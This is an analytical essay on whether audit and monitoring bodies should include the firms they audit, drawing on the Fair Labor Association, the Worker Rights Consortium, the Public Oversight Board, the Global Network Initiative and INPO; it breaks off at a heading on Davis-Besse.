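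Member dues are the main source of income for the Fair Labor Association (FLA), according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and monitoring fees, grants and project fees supply the rest. Anner used tax filings to estimate the companies' share. The FLA took in $4.35 million in 2010, including $3.7 million in dues, about two-thirds of which came from companies. Companies also paid about $360,000 in monitoring and workshop fees. These payments made up roughly 65% of the FLA's income that year.

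### How each chooses factories and publishes results

Under the 1999 charter, a company hired its own monitors from those the FLA had accredited. Under the 2021 charter, FLA staff choose both the factories and the monitors. They select factories partly at random and partly by risk, starting at 5% of a company's factories in the programme. The company pays an FLA subsidiary, and the subsidiary pays for the visits. The Gujarat reform also took the choice of auditor away from the firm and paid auditors from a central pool. A brand that dislikes a finding cannot replace the monitor, but it can leave the FLA and stop paying dues.

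The 2021 charter also limits other business between monitors and the companies they check. A monitor generally may not check a company if, in the previous two years, it sold that company other services worth more than $100,000 or a quarter of the monitor's annual revenue. The FLA's executive director can waive this limit for a monitor with effective safeguards.

The FLA publishes each assessment with the brand, the country, the violations and the corrective actions, but withholds the factory's name. The board approves the text of broader reports on whether a company meets the standards, and the company sees its report five business days before the public does.

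Anyone can also complain to the FLA about a member's factory. The company may then take up to 45 days to do its own investigation before the FLA sends an assessor. If the company refuses to go further, FLA staff cannot force access to the factory, and they close the case and publish a summary of it.

According to Anner, the WRC invites workers to complain, investigates their complaints, and posts reports that name the factory. It covers only university goods, while the FLA also covers its members' other products. In 2008, according to Carroll and Chang, the WRC's board consisted of representatives from United Students Against Sweatshops, member universities and NGOs allied with labour.

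### The reasons they give

The WRC says it chose to "maintain independence from licensees in terms of organizational governance and funding". It argues that this makes its reports more credible and lets it get information from workers and their advocates that other monitors cannot get.

The second claim goes beyond the usual worry that auditors hide what they find. A worker who might lose her job for talking has to decide whether to trust the interviewer, and she may say less if her factory's biggest customer sits on the monitor's board. In DeAngelo's terms, the appearance of independence would then affect the chance of discovering a breach as well as the chance of reporting it.

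The FLA describes its aim as a future in which "all stakeholders have a seat at the table". In a 2010 talk that Anner quotes, its former president, Auret van Heerden, gave a more specific reason for including brands, which he said had "harnessed the power of the contract". A factory that ignores local labour law may still obey a code if its largest customer insists on it. Cividep India, an NGO with a seat on the FLA's board, says in an FLA recruitment flyer that direct access to brands helps it raise problems and move towards fixing them.

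The WRC's argument is mainly about finding violations and the FLA's is mainly about fixing them, so both could be right. But the WRC also reports that licensees played a central part in every case where its investigations led to successful fixes, so those companies did not need a seat on its board to help.

### What Anner found in 805 audits

Anner expected companies to want both legitimacy and control over their supply chains from a monitor. They gain legitimacy when the monitor finds locked fire exits and unpaid wages before a journalist does, but a strong union threatens their control. Anner therefore expected a monitor that depends on companies to emphasise safety, pay and hours over freedom of association.

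Companies pay the dues, sit on the board and can move to a less demanding scheme. The monitor's staff know this, so they have reason to avoid anything that would make a company leave, even if nobody orders them to.

To test the idea, Anner coded all 805 factory audits the FLA conducted from 2002 to 2010. He recorded each violation, grouped the violations by subject, and calculated averages for each country. He considered the FLA a hard test for his theory because NGOs sat on its board and its code had unusually detailed rules on union rights, with 24 benchmarks.

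The audits recorded 14,401 violations, or about 18 per factory. Health and safety accounted for 40% of them, wages, benefits and hours for 31%, and freedom of association for 5%.

The 5% figure is weak evidence by itself. It amounts to about 0.9 violations per factory, compared with about seven for health and safety. A single building can have a blocked exit, a missing permit and a dozen unguarded machines, while a manager who sacks union organisers may add only one or two violations to the count. The share of violations also does not show how many factories had any problem with union rights.

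Anner's other comparisons are stronger evidence. In nine years FLA auditors recorded no violations of freedom of association in Sri Lanka, Jordan, the Dominican Republic or Guatemala, although two independent sets of country ratings placed Guatemala among the worst offenders. In 2004 the auditors recorded no cases of union blacklisting anywhere in the world, while the US State Department found strong evidence of it in clothing export zones in regions such as Central America.

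Anner also checked whether the FLA found more violations in countries with worse ratings. The FLA's findings had a correlation of 0.16 with one set of ratings and 0.31 with the other, while the two sets had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. This suggests that the audits missed violations, but the ratings describe whole countries and the FLA audited only about 120 factories a year worldwide, so many of its country averages must come from a few visits.

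He then looked at whether companies fixed the violations that auditors found. By the FLA's own count for 2007 to 2010, companies fully or partly fixed 38.5% of violations of freedom of association, the lowest rate for any subject, compared with an average of about 72% for the others. The FLA explained that these violations were especially complex and took longer to fix.

That is plausible, but the proposed remedies were also mild. Of those for violations of union rights in audits from 2007 to 2009, 47% were to write a policy and 27% were to complete training. Anner points out that training helps an employer who does not understand the law, but not one who is breaking a union on purpose. Anner also found no case from 2002 to 2009 in which a factory was penalized for such a violation. By contrast, member companies had "zero-tolerance" policies on child and forced labour and would drop a supplier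 for using either.

### Russell Athletic in Honduras

Russell Athletic, a sportswear company and FLA member, owned a factory called Jerzees de Honduras. In July 2008 its managers began bargaining with the workers' union. Workers said managers harassed them and threatened to close the plant because of the union. By October the talks had reached an impasse, and Russell announced it would close the plant for economic reasons.

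The FLA obtained three reports, which Anner summarises:

- The Cahn Group visited the headquarters of Russell's parent company in Kentucky. It concluded that demand for fleece had fallen, partly because it found no document there showing a plan to get rid of the union. It added that a fuller answer would require investigation in Honduras.
- ALGI, an auditing firm that the FLA had accredited, found no tangible evidence to show "beyond a shadow of doubt" that the factory had discriminated against the union.
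- Adrian Goldin, a consultant to the International Labour Organization (ILO), examined the case after labour groups had filed ten procedural challenges to ALGI's work. He concluded that the union's existence and activity had determined the closure, at least to a significant extent.

Goldin also criticised ALGI's auditors for giving almost no weight to workers' testimony and for interviewing many of the workers inside the factory and in groups. A plant manager stood outside the door for part of the time.

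After receiving all three reports, the FLA decided that the closure was mainly a business matter. Students then campaigned against Russell, and about 110 universities ended their contracts with it or let them lapse. Lynda Yanz of the Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian group that campaigns for garment workers, pressured the FLA from inside its board. The FLA eventually ruled that Russell had violated freedom of association and placed it under review. Russell reopened the factory, recognised the union and bargained with it.

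The FLA had a detailed finding from an expert and set it aside, so the usual excuse for weak monitoring of union rights, that violations are hard to detect, does not apply here. Anner blames the burden of proof. ILO experts say the employer should have to disprove a violation once workers have given a reasonable indication of it, but ALGI in effect required the workers to prove their case beyond doubt.

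The FLA's conclusion and Goldin's could both have been true, since a company can close a plant mainly to save money and partly to escape a union. But under the benchmarks that Anner reprints, an employment decision based even "in part" on union activity is a violation, and an employer who closes a plant during a union dispute must provide proof of its reasons. If those rules already applied in 2008, the FLA should have asked whether union activity played any part in the closure, not just whether the company had economic reasons for it.

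Anner does not show that company directors caused the first decision. He gives no record of their votes or of any pressure on the staff. The decision fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler one, in which auditors trust documents more than people and employers have most of the documents. The correction depended heavily on universities, which controlled contracts that Russell wanted.

### Apple and Foxconn

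Foxconn makes iPhones and iPads for Apple in China. Thirteen of its workers had reportedly killed themselves by 2010, and in 2011 a dust explosion at one of its plants killed three people and injured 15. In January 2012 Apple announced that the FLA would inspect Foxconn. Apple had joined the FLA and paid $250,000 in dues, and it paid another six-figure sum for the investigation.

The FLA's report on Foxconn was 197 pages long, while most of its audit reports had fewer than 16. Of the workers who took part, 43% had experienced or witnessed an accident. Foxconn paid unscheduled overtime in half-hour blocks, so a worker who stayed 29 extra minutes received nothing for them. The FLA gave Foxconn specific instructions for fixing these problems and noted that the company had already dealt with many of the safety violations, such as blocked exits.

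The FLA did look at union rights at Foxconn. It found that senior staff and managers dominated the union, that most workers did not know the union represented them, and that most had never heard of their collective agreement. The employee handbook banned strikes. The FLA called for union elections without management interference, copies of the agreement for workers, and removal of the strike ban.

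Anner objected that these measures left the main problems untouched. Every union in China had to belong to the official one, whoever won the election. Handing out the agreement achieved little if managers had in effect negotiated it with themselves. Deleting the handbook clause gave no one the right to strike, and Foxconn's managers pointed out in their defence that the clause only restated the law.

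He also criticised the FLA for giving Foxconn 15 months, until July 2013, to bring working hours within the legal limit. In his view, a private American organisation had no clear authority to let a company keep breaking Chinese law. The FLA could reply that nobody else was enforcing the limit, and van Heerden had argued in general terms that governments had lost the will and the ability to protect workers.

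Anner also objects that the FLA traced the illegal overtime to high staff turnover and did not mention Apple's own ordering practices. Yet Apple had once changed an iPhone screen at such short notice that Foxconn woke its workers at midnight and started them on a 12-hour shift within half an hour.

Leaving out Apple's ordering practices is harder to defend than the weak remedies on unions. The FLA could not change Chinese law, but it could have described how Apple, its own member, placed orders. Apple was paying for the report and had an interest in keeping the focus on the factory. Anner has no evidence that Apple asked for that focus, and FLA audits in those years mostly looked at factories anyway. But if a monitor examines only suppliers, a buyer can escape blame without influencing any inspectors.

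### How much the boards explain

Anner also coded the WRC's reports from 2002 to 2010 and found that the WRC was six times more likely than the FLA to find violations of freedom of association. He attributes this to the influence of labour on the WRC and of companies on the FLA. However, the WRC's 56 investigations mostly followed complaints, while the FLA's 805 audits were mostly of sampled factories.

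How a monitor chooses factories could greatly affect how many violations it reports. Suppose, using invented figures, that managers suppress unions in 10% of all factories but in 60% of those where workers have complained. Two equally independent, honest and skilful monitors each detect half of the cases they encounter. The one that visits a random sample will report violations in 5% of the factories it visits, while the one that follows complaints will report them in 30%, six times the rate.

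The FLA's own complaint investigations suggest that something like this happened. From 2002 to 2010 it investigated 19 complaints from outsiders, and freedom of association accounted for 32% of the violations in those cases, compared with 5% in its ordinary audits. The same board governed both kinds of investigation, and companies helped to fund both, yet the gap was about as large as the one between the FLA and the WRC. Starting from complaints could therefore explain much of the difference between the two organisations, even if their boards had no effect.

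Nineteen cases is a small number, and the FLA decided which complaints to accept. A monitor influenced by companies might also rely on audits because it knows that complaints will produce more trouble over unions. In that case the board would have influenced the choice of method.

A monitor that relies on complaints may also never hear about the most tightly controlled factories, because workers with no union and no outside allies seldom file them. Central America and the Caribbean, where local unions have long had allies abroad, produced 58% of the complaints that the FLA investigated. Only three came from China and none from Vietnam, though the two countries had more than half of the workers at members' suppliers.

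Anner compares the FLA in Vietnam with Better Work, a factory inspection programme run by the ILO and the World Bank. FLA auditors found an average of about one violation per factory across the 24 benchmarks on freedom of association. Better Work reported in 2010 that 57% of factories violated collective bargaining rights and that all of them violated the right to form independent unions.

The 100% figure mostly reflects Vietnamese law at the time, which factory managers could not change. FLA auditors also wrote in 2008 that every factory in the country failed this part of the code. The collective bargaining figure is better evidence that the FLA was missing violations at individual factories, although the two programmes scored factories differently.

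Better Work complicates the case for excluding companies, however, because it reported more violations even though employers took part. Anner credits its results to the participation of the ILO and of Vietnam's "tripartite" partners, which are government, workers and employers. The FLA's main problem in those years may have been the absence of unions rather than the presence of companies.

Comparing the FLA with the WRC cannot separate the effect of having companies on the board from the effect of having labour's allies there, because the two boards differed in both respects. The WRC's board had labour's allies and no companies. Those allies have interests too, and may look harder for violations of union rights than for safety problems such as a missing fire extinguisher. Anner's recommendations mostly concern the role of labour. He wants larger, more representative labour groups in governance,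 more investigations of complaints, and a fairer burden of proof. He does not call for the FLA to remove its company directors.

### What a fair comparison would need

In a fair test, both monitors would inspect the same factories at about the same time, without seeing each other's results. They would use the same list of violations and have similar budgets. Researchers would count the factories where each monitor found a given problem, so that one factory with 12 faulty machines did not dominate the results. They would also need an independent check, such as confidential interviews away from the factory, because the monitor that reports more violations is not necessarily more accurate.

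To separate the effect of the board from the effect of how factories are chosen, each monitor would have to visit both randomly chosen factories and factories where workers had complained. If the WRC found more violations of union rights than the other monitor in both groups, its board, staff or reputation with workers would be a likelier explanation than its choice of factories. Testing whether the absence of companies or the presence of labour on the WRC's board made the difference would require at least one more monitor, with neither on its board.

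The published records do not yet allow this. Anner could not re-check the FLA's audits because the reports left out the factories' names. Members now publish their factory lists, but the FLA still identifies assessments only by company, country and year, which is often not enough to identify the factory. The two monitors' work also overlaps less than it used to. According to the Fair Labor Association's *Manufacturing Assessments* page, licensees stopped receiving its standard factory assessments in 2022, and the WRC covers only university goods.

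The OECD's *Alignment assessment of the Fair Labor Accreditation for manufacturing* compares the FLA's written standards and policies with the OECD's guidance. It does not test what inspectors find, so it does not fill the gap. Complaint cases are more promising because the FLA names some of the factories involved, such as Hong Seng Knitting. Researchers could look for cases that the WRC also investigated and compare the evidence, findings and dates. They would learn how each monitor handles a dispute, but not how many violations either one misses in factories where nobody complains.

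## The argument for excluding audited firms

The WRC's ban on licensees rests on an argument that could apply to audit bodies in any industry. It has five premises:

1. Firms that join an audit body can shape its standard, its budget or its leadership.
2. They have reason to use that power to soften findings.
3. Outsiders cannot tell softened findings from sound ones.
4. Outsiders therefore stop trusting the body, even when its findings are honest.
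5. Excluding the firms removes their power at an acceptable cost.

An audit body can lose outsiders' trust just by appearing to be influenced by the firms it checks, even if no one has softened a finding. A body that defends its accuracy therefore still has to address the appearance of influence.

### How accounting firms used their power over the Public Oversight Board

From 1977 to 2002 the Public Oversight Board watched over American accounting firms, which themselves audit other companies. The board's last chairman, Charles Bowsher, told the Senate that it began when Congress was considering whether to regulate the profession after a large bankruptcy and a scandal over corporate bribes. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, set up a system of self-regulation instead. Firms that audited public companies joined a section of the AICPA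 and reviewed one another's work, and the board oversaw the system on the public's behalf.

The Public Oversight Board had strong formal protection. It appointed its own members and staff and set its own budget, according to its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). None of its five members in 2001 worked for an accounting firm, although two had once been partners in one. But its money came from the dues of the section's roughly 1,200 member firms, and the section paid the invoices.

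On 9 December 1999 Lynn Turner, chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked the board for a special review of whether the firms were obeying the rules on independence, which forbid auditors to invest in their clients. The board agreed on 21 December. Two weeks later, the SEC announced that an investigation at one firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), had uncovered more than 8,000 violations.

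The board presented its plan for reviewing the eight largest firms to a committee of the section. On 3 May 2000 the section's director, David Brumbeloe (2000), replied for the committee that the section would not pay any invoice that included charges for the reviews until it and the board had decided that the reviews would take place and everyone had agreed on the plan. The section also put off the board's request for a firm to volunteer to help revise the plan.

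The two sides described this letter differently. In *Renewing the Covenant With Investors* (2000), a speech given a week later, SEC chairman Levitt called it a cut-off and said the board's funding had never been a problem before. Brumbeloe told the magazine CFO that he had meant only to suspend the work until the parties agreed on its scope. The Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000) reported that the AICPA soon announced it had fully reinstated the funding. Much later, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Lynn Turner on Legislation That Would Eliminate the PCAOB*, Turner recalled that the firms had withheld all the board's money, but the letter covered only invoices that included the special reviews. Even on the mildest reading, the section was claiming a veto over an investigation of its own members.

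The special reviews never went ahead. The SEC's *All Big 5 Accounting Firms Agree To Participate in Voluntary Program* (2000) announced a replacement on 7 June. Each of the five largest firms would hire outside lawyers to oversee a review of its people's investments over at least nine months. The firm would report violations to the SEC and to the audit committees of the clients concerned. In return, SEC staff would not recommend enforcement action except for the most serious violations.

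The board's role shrank to checking the firms' systems for preventing violations. In a letter dated 13 September, the SEC (2000) asked the board to do this "in lieu of" the special review and specified that the board's public reports would not disclose violations. Turner, who signed the letter, wrote that SEC staff had negotiated the new terms in light of the funding cut-off. The firms' refusal to pay therefore changed what the board could investigate, although the SEC still obtained a review of past violations by other means.

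The board did not complete the smaller job either. It asked the firms for documents in July 2001 and still did not have them in mid-January 2002. It also failed to get the firms to sign a confidentiality agreement. By then the AICPA had agreed to pay, so the obstacle was access to the documents. A board with its own income but no power to demand documents could have failed in the same way.

### The end of the board

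The board had also wanted a formal charter to strengthen its independence, and got one in February 2001 after more than a year of negotiation with the AICPA and the firms. Bowsher testified that the AICPA and its section had insisted on a cap on the board's funding. The Public Oversight Board put the initial ceiling at $5.2 million, with more available if needed.

On 17 January 2002, as the collapse of the energy company Enron raised questions about its auditor, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt proposed a new system of oversight. He had discussed it with the AICPA and the five largest firms but not with the board. The board voted unanimously on 20 January to disband. Bowsher (2002) wrote to Pitt the next day that the proposal left no place for it. Pitt (2002) disagreed, saying he wanted to strengthen the board and separate it from the AICPA, and urged the members to reconsider. They refused, and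 Bowsher (2002) explained in a second letter that they could not oversee the profession effectively and would mislead the public by appearing to do so. The board closed on 1 May.

The board's members resigned in protest; the firms did not abolish it. The members were protesting mainly at the SEC's private talks, and gave the funding dispute, the failed reviews and the struggle over the charter as further reasons. The records contain no example of the firms softening a finding, because the firms stopped the special reviews before there were any findings. Those reviews concerned auditors' investments, so completing them might not have helped expose Enron's accounts.

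The episode is still good evidence that firms can have power over an audit body without holding a seat on it. The 1,200 firms paid their dues through an association, and a committee of that association could withhold the money on behalf of them all. If each firm had paid the board directly, a defender of membership could rightly say that no one firm had any leverage.

The firms were divided, however. Levitt praised Ernst & Young and PwC for repudiating the decision. Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008) reports that PwC's chief executive publicly offered to pay his firm's share of the reviews and urged the other firms to do the same. PwC had already been through its own investigation, so it had less to lose than its rivals. A powerful regulator also publicly rebuked the refusal to pay, and the AICPA reversed it within weeks. A private monitor without a regulator's backing would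 probably have had a harder time securing payment.

### When members would want softer findings

Members also have reasons to keep an audit body strict. They pay for its good name, and a scandal at one firm can discredit the label they all use. An honest firm does not want to lose sales to a rival that cheats. This objection is strong when a board is deciding about a single firm, but weaker when it is making a rule for all firms.

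Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit body has 20 member firms and that softening a finding saves the audited firm $2 million. There is a 10% chance that the public finds out, which would cost the members $10 million in lost reputation, shared equally. The expected loss is therefore $1 million, or $50,000 for each member.

If one firm asks the board to soften its finding, the other 19 would each expect to lose $50,000 and gain nothing, so they should refuse. But suppose the members vote on whether to drop a check that would produce a finding like this at every firm. Each firm would save $2 million and expect to lose $50,000 for each of the 20 missing findings, or $1 million in total, so all 20 should vote to drop the check. They should vote to keep it only if the chance of the public finding out about each missing finding rose above 20%.

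Members who would never protect a cheating rival may therefore agree to avoid a question that would embarrass them all. The accounting firms' behaviour in 2000 fits this pattern. The special reviews threatened several large firms at once, and one of the two that broke ranks had already had its violations exposed. Stephen Butler, chairman of KPMG, another large firm, told CFO magazine that March that there was "absolutely no value" in going back over years of investments, though he was happy to show the board the firm's new system for the future.

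The model leaves out directors who act on conscience or take a longer view. Some of the FLA's company directors must have supported its 2014 rule on basic pay, which was hardly in their short-term interest. The model also assumes that companies have the votes to drop a check, but on many boards they hold only a minority. A minority with a veto can still block a new check, which has much the same effect as dropping one if the body has never checked that issue before.

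### What two resignations show about trust

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is a useful test of whether outsiders trust an audit body that companies help to govern. Its members are technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. The companies commit to common principles for responding when governments ask them to block content or hand over users' data, and outside assessors review how the companies carry out those principles. Companies were involved from the start. A group of internet companies asked for help in November 2005, according to BSR's *What Does the Global Network Initiative Tell Us* (2010), by one of the people who ran the founding talks. The talks led to GNI's launch in 2008. The new directors GNI announced in 2014 included employees of Google and LinkedIn, alongside an independent chair, according to its *GNI Presents 2013 Annual Report* (2014).

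The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and founding member of GNI, resigned in October 2013 after leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. EFF (2013) wrote in its resignation letter that secret government orders prevented companies from telling fellow members how far they had compromised their users' security, so it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what the companies told it. It also did not believe that audits of the companies would uncover these problems, "no matter how independent" the audits were.

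EFF acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the secrecy and that GNI had asked for permission to say more. It also credited GNI with helping to make companies more aware of censorship and surveillance. It did not accuse the companies of softening anything. Its only complaint about the model itself was a milder, long-standing doubt that such groups could take positions quickly and bluntly enough.

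EFF's resignation from GNI supports the premise that outsiders cannot distinguish a sound finding from an incomplete one, because even EFF, which took part in GNI's confidential discussions, could not tell the difference. EFF also lost trust in the process, and announced in a press release that it could no longer stand behind the credibility of GNI's assessments of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. But the resignation is poor evidence for excluding companies, because removing Google's employee from the board would not have revealed any secret orders.

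The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left GNI in February 2016 for reasons closer to the argument for exclusion. It had expected GNI to set and enforce common standards. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), the centre's directors wrote that over the previous year the board had "retreated" from examining whether companies complied. They also complained that members disagreed about what GNI was for, and that it had an annual budget of well under $1 million and struggled with its most basic functions.

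The immediate dispute was over seven telecom companies that wanted to join GNI. The centre proposed admitting them as observers for a year and settling the terms of full membership after GNI had dealt with its other problems. The board instead set the terms immediately. Labowitz and Posner (2016), in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, told GNI's leaders that the board and members had "insufficient appetite" for tackling these questions.

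If the centre was right, GNI's board weakened a general check on all its companies, as the model of 20 firms would predict. But the centre did not attribute this to the company directors, who shared the board with human rights groups, academics and investors. GNI might also have cut back on compliance work for lack of money. The resignation shows that a well-informed member lost confidence in how GNI held companies to account, but it does not show how much the companies had to do with it.

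The Global Network Initiative (GNI) responded to the surveillance leaks by campaigning against the secrecy. Three weeks after EFF left, GNI's *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013) backed six technology companies' call for more transparency and oversight. Later that month, GNI joined companies and civil society groups in an open letter to Congress, which its *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013) describes. The campaign was a sensible answer to EFF's complaint, since only governments could lift the secrecy orders. In January 2014, GNI also published its assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. It did not give way on the NYU centre's main demand, and announced the telecom companies' observer status the same day the centre published its reasons for leaving.

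Others kept their confidence in GNI. Human Rights First's *GNI Report Details Yahoo!, Google, Microsoft’s Assessments of Human Rights Impact* called the assessments credible and independent, and argued that such schemes were needed where governments could not or would not regulate. Human Rights First was hardly neutral, since it had helped to establish GNI, but neither were the NYU centre's directors, who had worked on GNI's creation while employed at Human Rights First.

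### How much trust an honest body loses

The reactions to GNI suggest that the fourth premise is too strong. Informed people can disagree about a body with company members, and some will continue to trust it. In 2008, the FLA had more member universities than the WRC, even though brands sat on the FLA's board. Outsiders can also give a suspect body's findings less weight, which is more reasonable than rejecting them altogether.

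Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 out of 100 firms break the rules. A strict audit body passes the 50 honest firms and 10 offenders, so about 83% of the firms it passes are honest. A lenient body passes the 50 honest firms and 30 offenders, so only about 63% are honest. An outsider who thinks a body is equally likely to be strict or lenient should put the chance that a passing firm is honest at about 71%.

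If the body is strict, suspicion lowers the credibility of its passes by 12 percentage points. Outsiders can't judge its strictness by counting passes, because they don't know how many firms break the rules. Honest firms suffer too, because their certificates are worth less than they should be.

However, a failing grade is equally convincing from either body in the example, because neither ever fails an honest firm. A report that embarrasses a member may even be more persuasive when the member helps to fund the body that wrote it. The loss of trust affects only favorable findings, which is a serious problem for a body whose main job is to reassure people and a smaller one for a body that mostly investigates complaints.

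Outsiders can sometimes check an audit body's work, as the re-checks in Gujarat showed. If anyone could do this easily, there would be much less need to keep firms off the body's board. But re-checks require access to the same sites and documents, which the firm or the audit body usually controls. An audit body could weaken the case for exclusion by publishing more, such as the names of the sites it checks, though that would not have helped EFF with orders that the companies could not legally disclose.

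### What it costs to exclude firms

A monitor that excludes firms from membership has to replace whatever they were providing. The WRC manages without licensees' money because universities pay dues, and universities also have contracts that the licensees want to keep. By 2016, by contrast, GNI had failed to persuade foundations to give it significant long-term support, according to the NYU centre. A monitor in that position may have to choose between taking company money and closing down.

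The accounting board proposed that Congress create an institute to succeed it, with seven board members initially chosen by the heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury. Fees on public companies would fund the institute, so that the accounting profession could not withhold money as it had in 2000. The institute could also compel testimony and documents. Accountants would still advise it, but it would be independent of their firms.

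The subpoena power may have been the most important part. Bowsher complained that investigators under the old system did not normally see a firm's working papers or interview the staff involved, and could not force anyone to testify. Excluding the firms from the board and its funding would not have changed any of that.

In July 2002 the SEC proposed a less complete exclusion. Its *Framework for Enhancing the Quality of Financial Information* (2002), which listed the old board's ineffectiveness among the reasons for reform, called for a board dominated by people from outside the profession. Accounting firms and the companies they audited would still help pay for it, but through fees that the profession did not control. The SEC had concluded that the danger lay in the firms' ability to withhold money, and a compulsory fee would remove that ability without requiring a new source of income. Congress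 instead created the PCAOB that year.

A voluntary monitor cannot make anyone pay or open their files. The claim that the drawbacks of exclusion are acceptable is therefore strongest where a law or contract provides funding and access. Where neither does, a monitor that excludes firms may be highly trusted but able to inspect very little.

### Two imagined audit bodies

Two hypothetical audit bodies help to test whether excluding audited firms from membership is enough to make a body independent, and whether it is necessary.

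The first body inspects cranes. The state pays all its costs and gives its inspectors the right to enter any building site. Crane makers hold eight of the 11 seats on its board. They cannot cut its funding or keep inspectors off a site, but they can hire a timid director, decide that inspectors need not test the brakes, and keep reports secret for a year. Even if the inspectors honestly report every breach, the standard they apply might forbid almost nothing. Public funding does little to make this body independent because the makers control it through their votes.

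Taking away the makers' seats would solve the problem, but so would limiting what the board decides. Parliament could write the safety standard, a government department could appoint the director, and the law could require the inspectorate to publish every report within 30 days. The makers might then keep all eight seats but have little left to decide. A supporter of exclusion could fairly say that this still excludes the makers in practice. Even so, an audit body can be independent with firms on its board, provided they do not control the decisions that affect findings.

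The second body tests toys. Its board consists of doctors, teachers and consumer advocates, and no toy company has ever had a seat. But one company pays $900,000 of the body's $1 million budget to have its own toys tested. If that company leaves, most of the staff will lose their jobs. When a test on the company's best-selling doll gives a borderline result, the staff and the board know, without anyone threatening them, that an unfavourable report could make the company leave.

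This laboratory would satisfy a rule that only kept firms off the board, but not the WRC's rule, which covers money as well as seats. The laboratory could become more independent while still taking fees if it found 300 clients who each paid a small part of its budget and could leave only one at a time. If those clients then agreed to pay through their trade association, the laboratory would be in the same position as the accounting board in May 2000, with 300 payers and one committee deciding whether to pay the invoices.

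## The argument for admitting audited firms

Defenders of membership start from what an audit body loses when it excludes the firms it audits. They make five claims, and each could be true even if the others were false.

### Five claims and their objections

**Firms hold knowledge that outsiders lack.** In some industries, few people understand the equipment well enough to inspect it, and most of them work for the companies. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout, thought government regulators would probably never match the oil industry's expertise, partly because they cannot match its salaries. But an audit body can hire these experts, borrow them or ask their advice without giving their employers votes.

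**A company may give an audit body it belongs to access that it refuses outsiders**, because it trusts that body to keep its secrets. This matters most to auditors with no legal right of entry, such as evaluators who need a developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model. The objection is that a firm can withdraw or narrow access it gives voluntarily. A law or contract can require access without giving the firm a vote in the audit body.

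**Membership lets an audit body demand repairs and expel firms that refuse.** An outside auditor who finds a cracked pipe can often do little except publish the finding, whereas a member firm has already agreed to follow the body's rules. However, a body funded by dues loses money each time it expels a firm, and the firm may be glad to leave. Contracts can also require repairs, as clothing brands' contracts with their suppliers did under the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety.

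**Audited firms will fund an audit body when the public will not.** They can also stop paying, as the accounting firms threatened to do in 2000. A compulsory levy avoids this problem, but usually only a government can impose one, and politicians may then control the money. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, gets its funding from annual fees on the industry. According to the radio reporter Schaefer (2002), in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, Congress has often threatened to cut the NRC's budget.

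**Firms obey rules better when they helped to write them.** They may understand such rules better and find it harder to dismiss them as impractical. But they may also comply because the rules require very little. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association and main lobbyist, wrote many drilling standards that the US government then adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could reach. High compliance with such a standard is weak evidence of safety, so a fair test of this claim has to measure accidents or pollution.

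### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best example for defenders of membership. In 1979 a reactor core at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government rules. Two months later, in December, the industry created INPO.

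Formally, INPO has very little independence. Its board, which approves the budget, consists of senior industry executives, most of them chief executives. Each utility pays according to how many reactors it owns. In 2010 INPO had a budget of $99 million and about 400 employees, about 60 of them on long-term loan from the utilities. The oil spill commission, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, still described INPO's inspections as thorough.

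INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for that one inspection and had to come from other utilities. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. It examined both the equipment and how people behaved, and watched operators handle simulator exercises.

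INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president took the chief executives of the 26 utilities into a private room and showed them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant significant operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not mention the others.

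The grades also affected utilities' insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, could read the grades at INPO's office and charged less for sites with top ratings. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover. A clothing brand that dislikes the Fair Labor Association's findings has much less to lose by leaving.

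### What INPO achieved

The best-known study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. He drew on well over a hundred interviews and described appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and a dramatic improvement afterwards, and he saw INPO as a powerful force behind the change. Officials told him that each utility had previously behaved like an "island unto itself". Many executives had thought a nuclear plant was much like a coal or gas plant and concentrated on its output, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

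The oil spill commission reported that the industry had greatly reduced the number of automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and credited INPO with part of the improvement in safety. It is hard to say how large a part, because the NRC, the insurers and the government's workplace safety agency also inspected the plants, and because all the utilities belonged to INPO, which left no non-members for comparison.

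INPO's treatment of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant, is more direct evidence. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent more letters. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. An industry panel INPO convened then condemned the company's restart plan as seriously flawed. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

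Peach Bottom shows that members will sometimes act against a fellow member. But at least three years passed between the first reports and the firings, and INPO's pressure had not been enough by the time the government closed the plant.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

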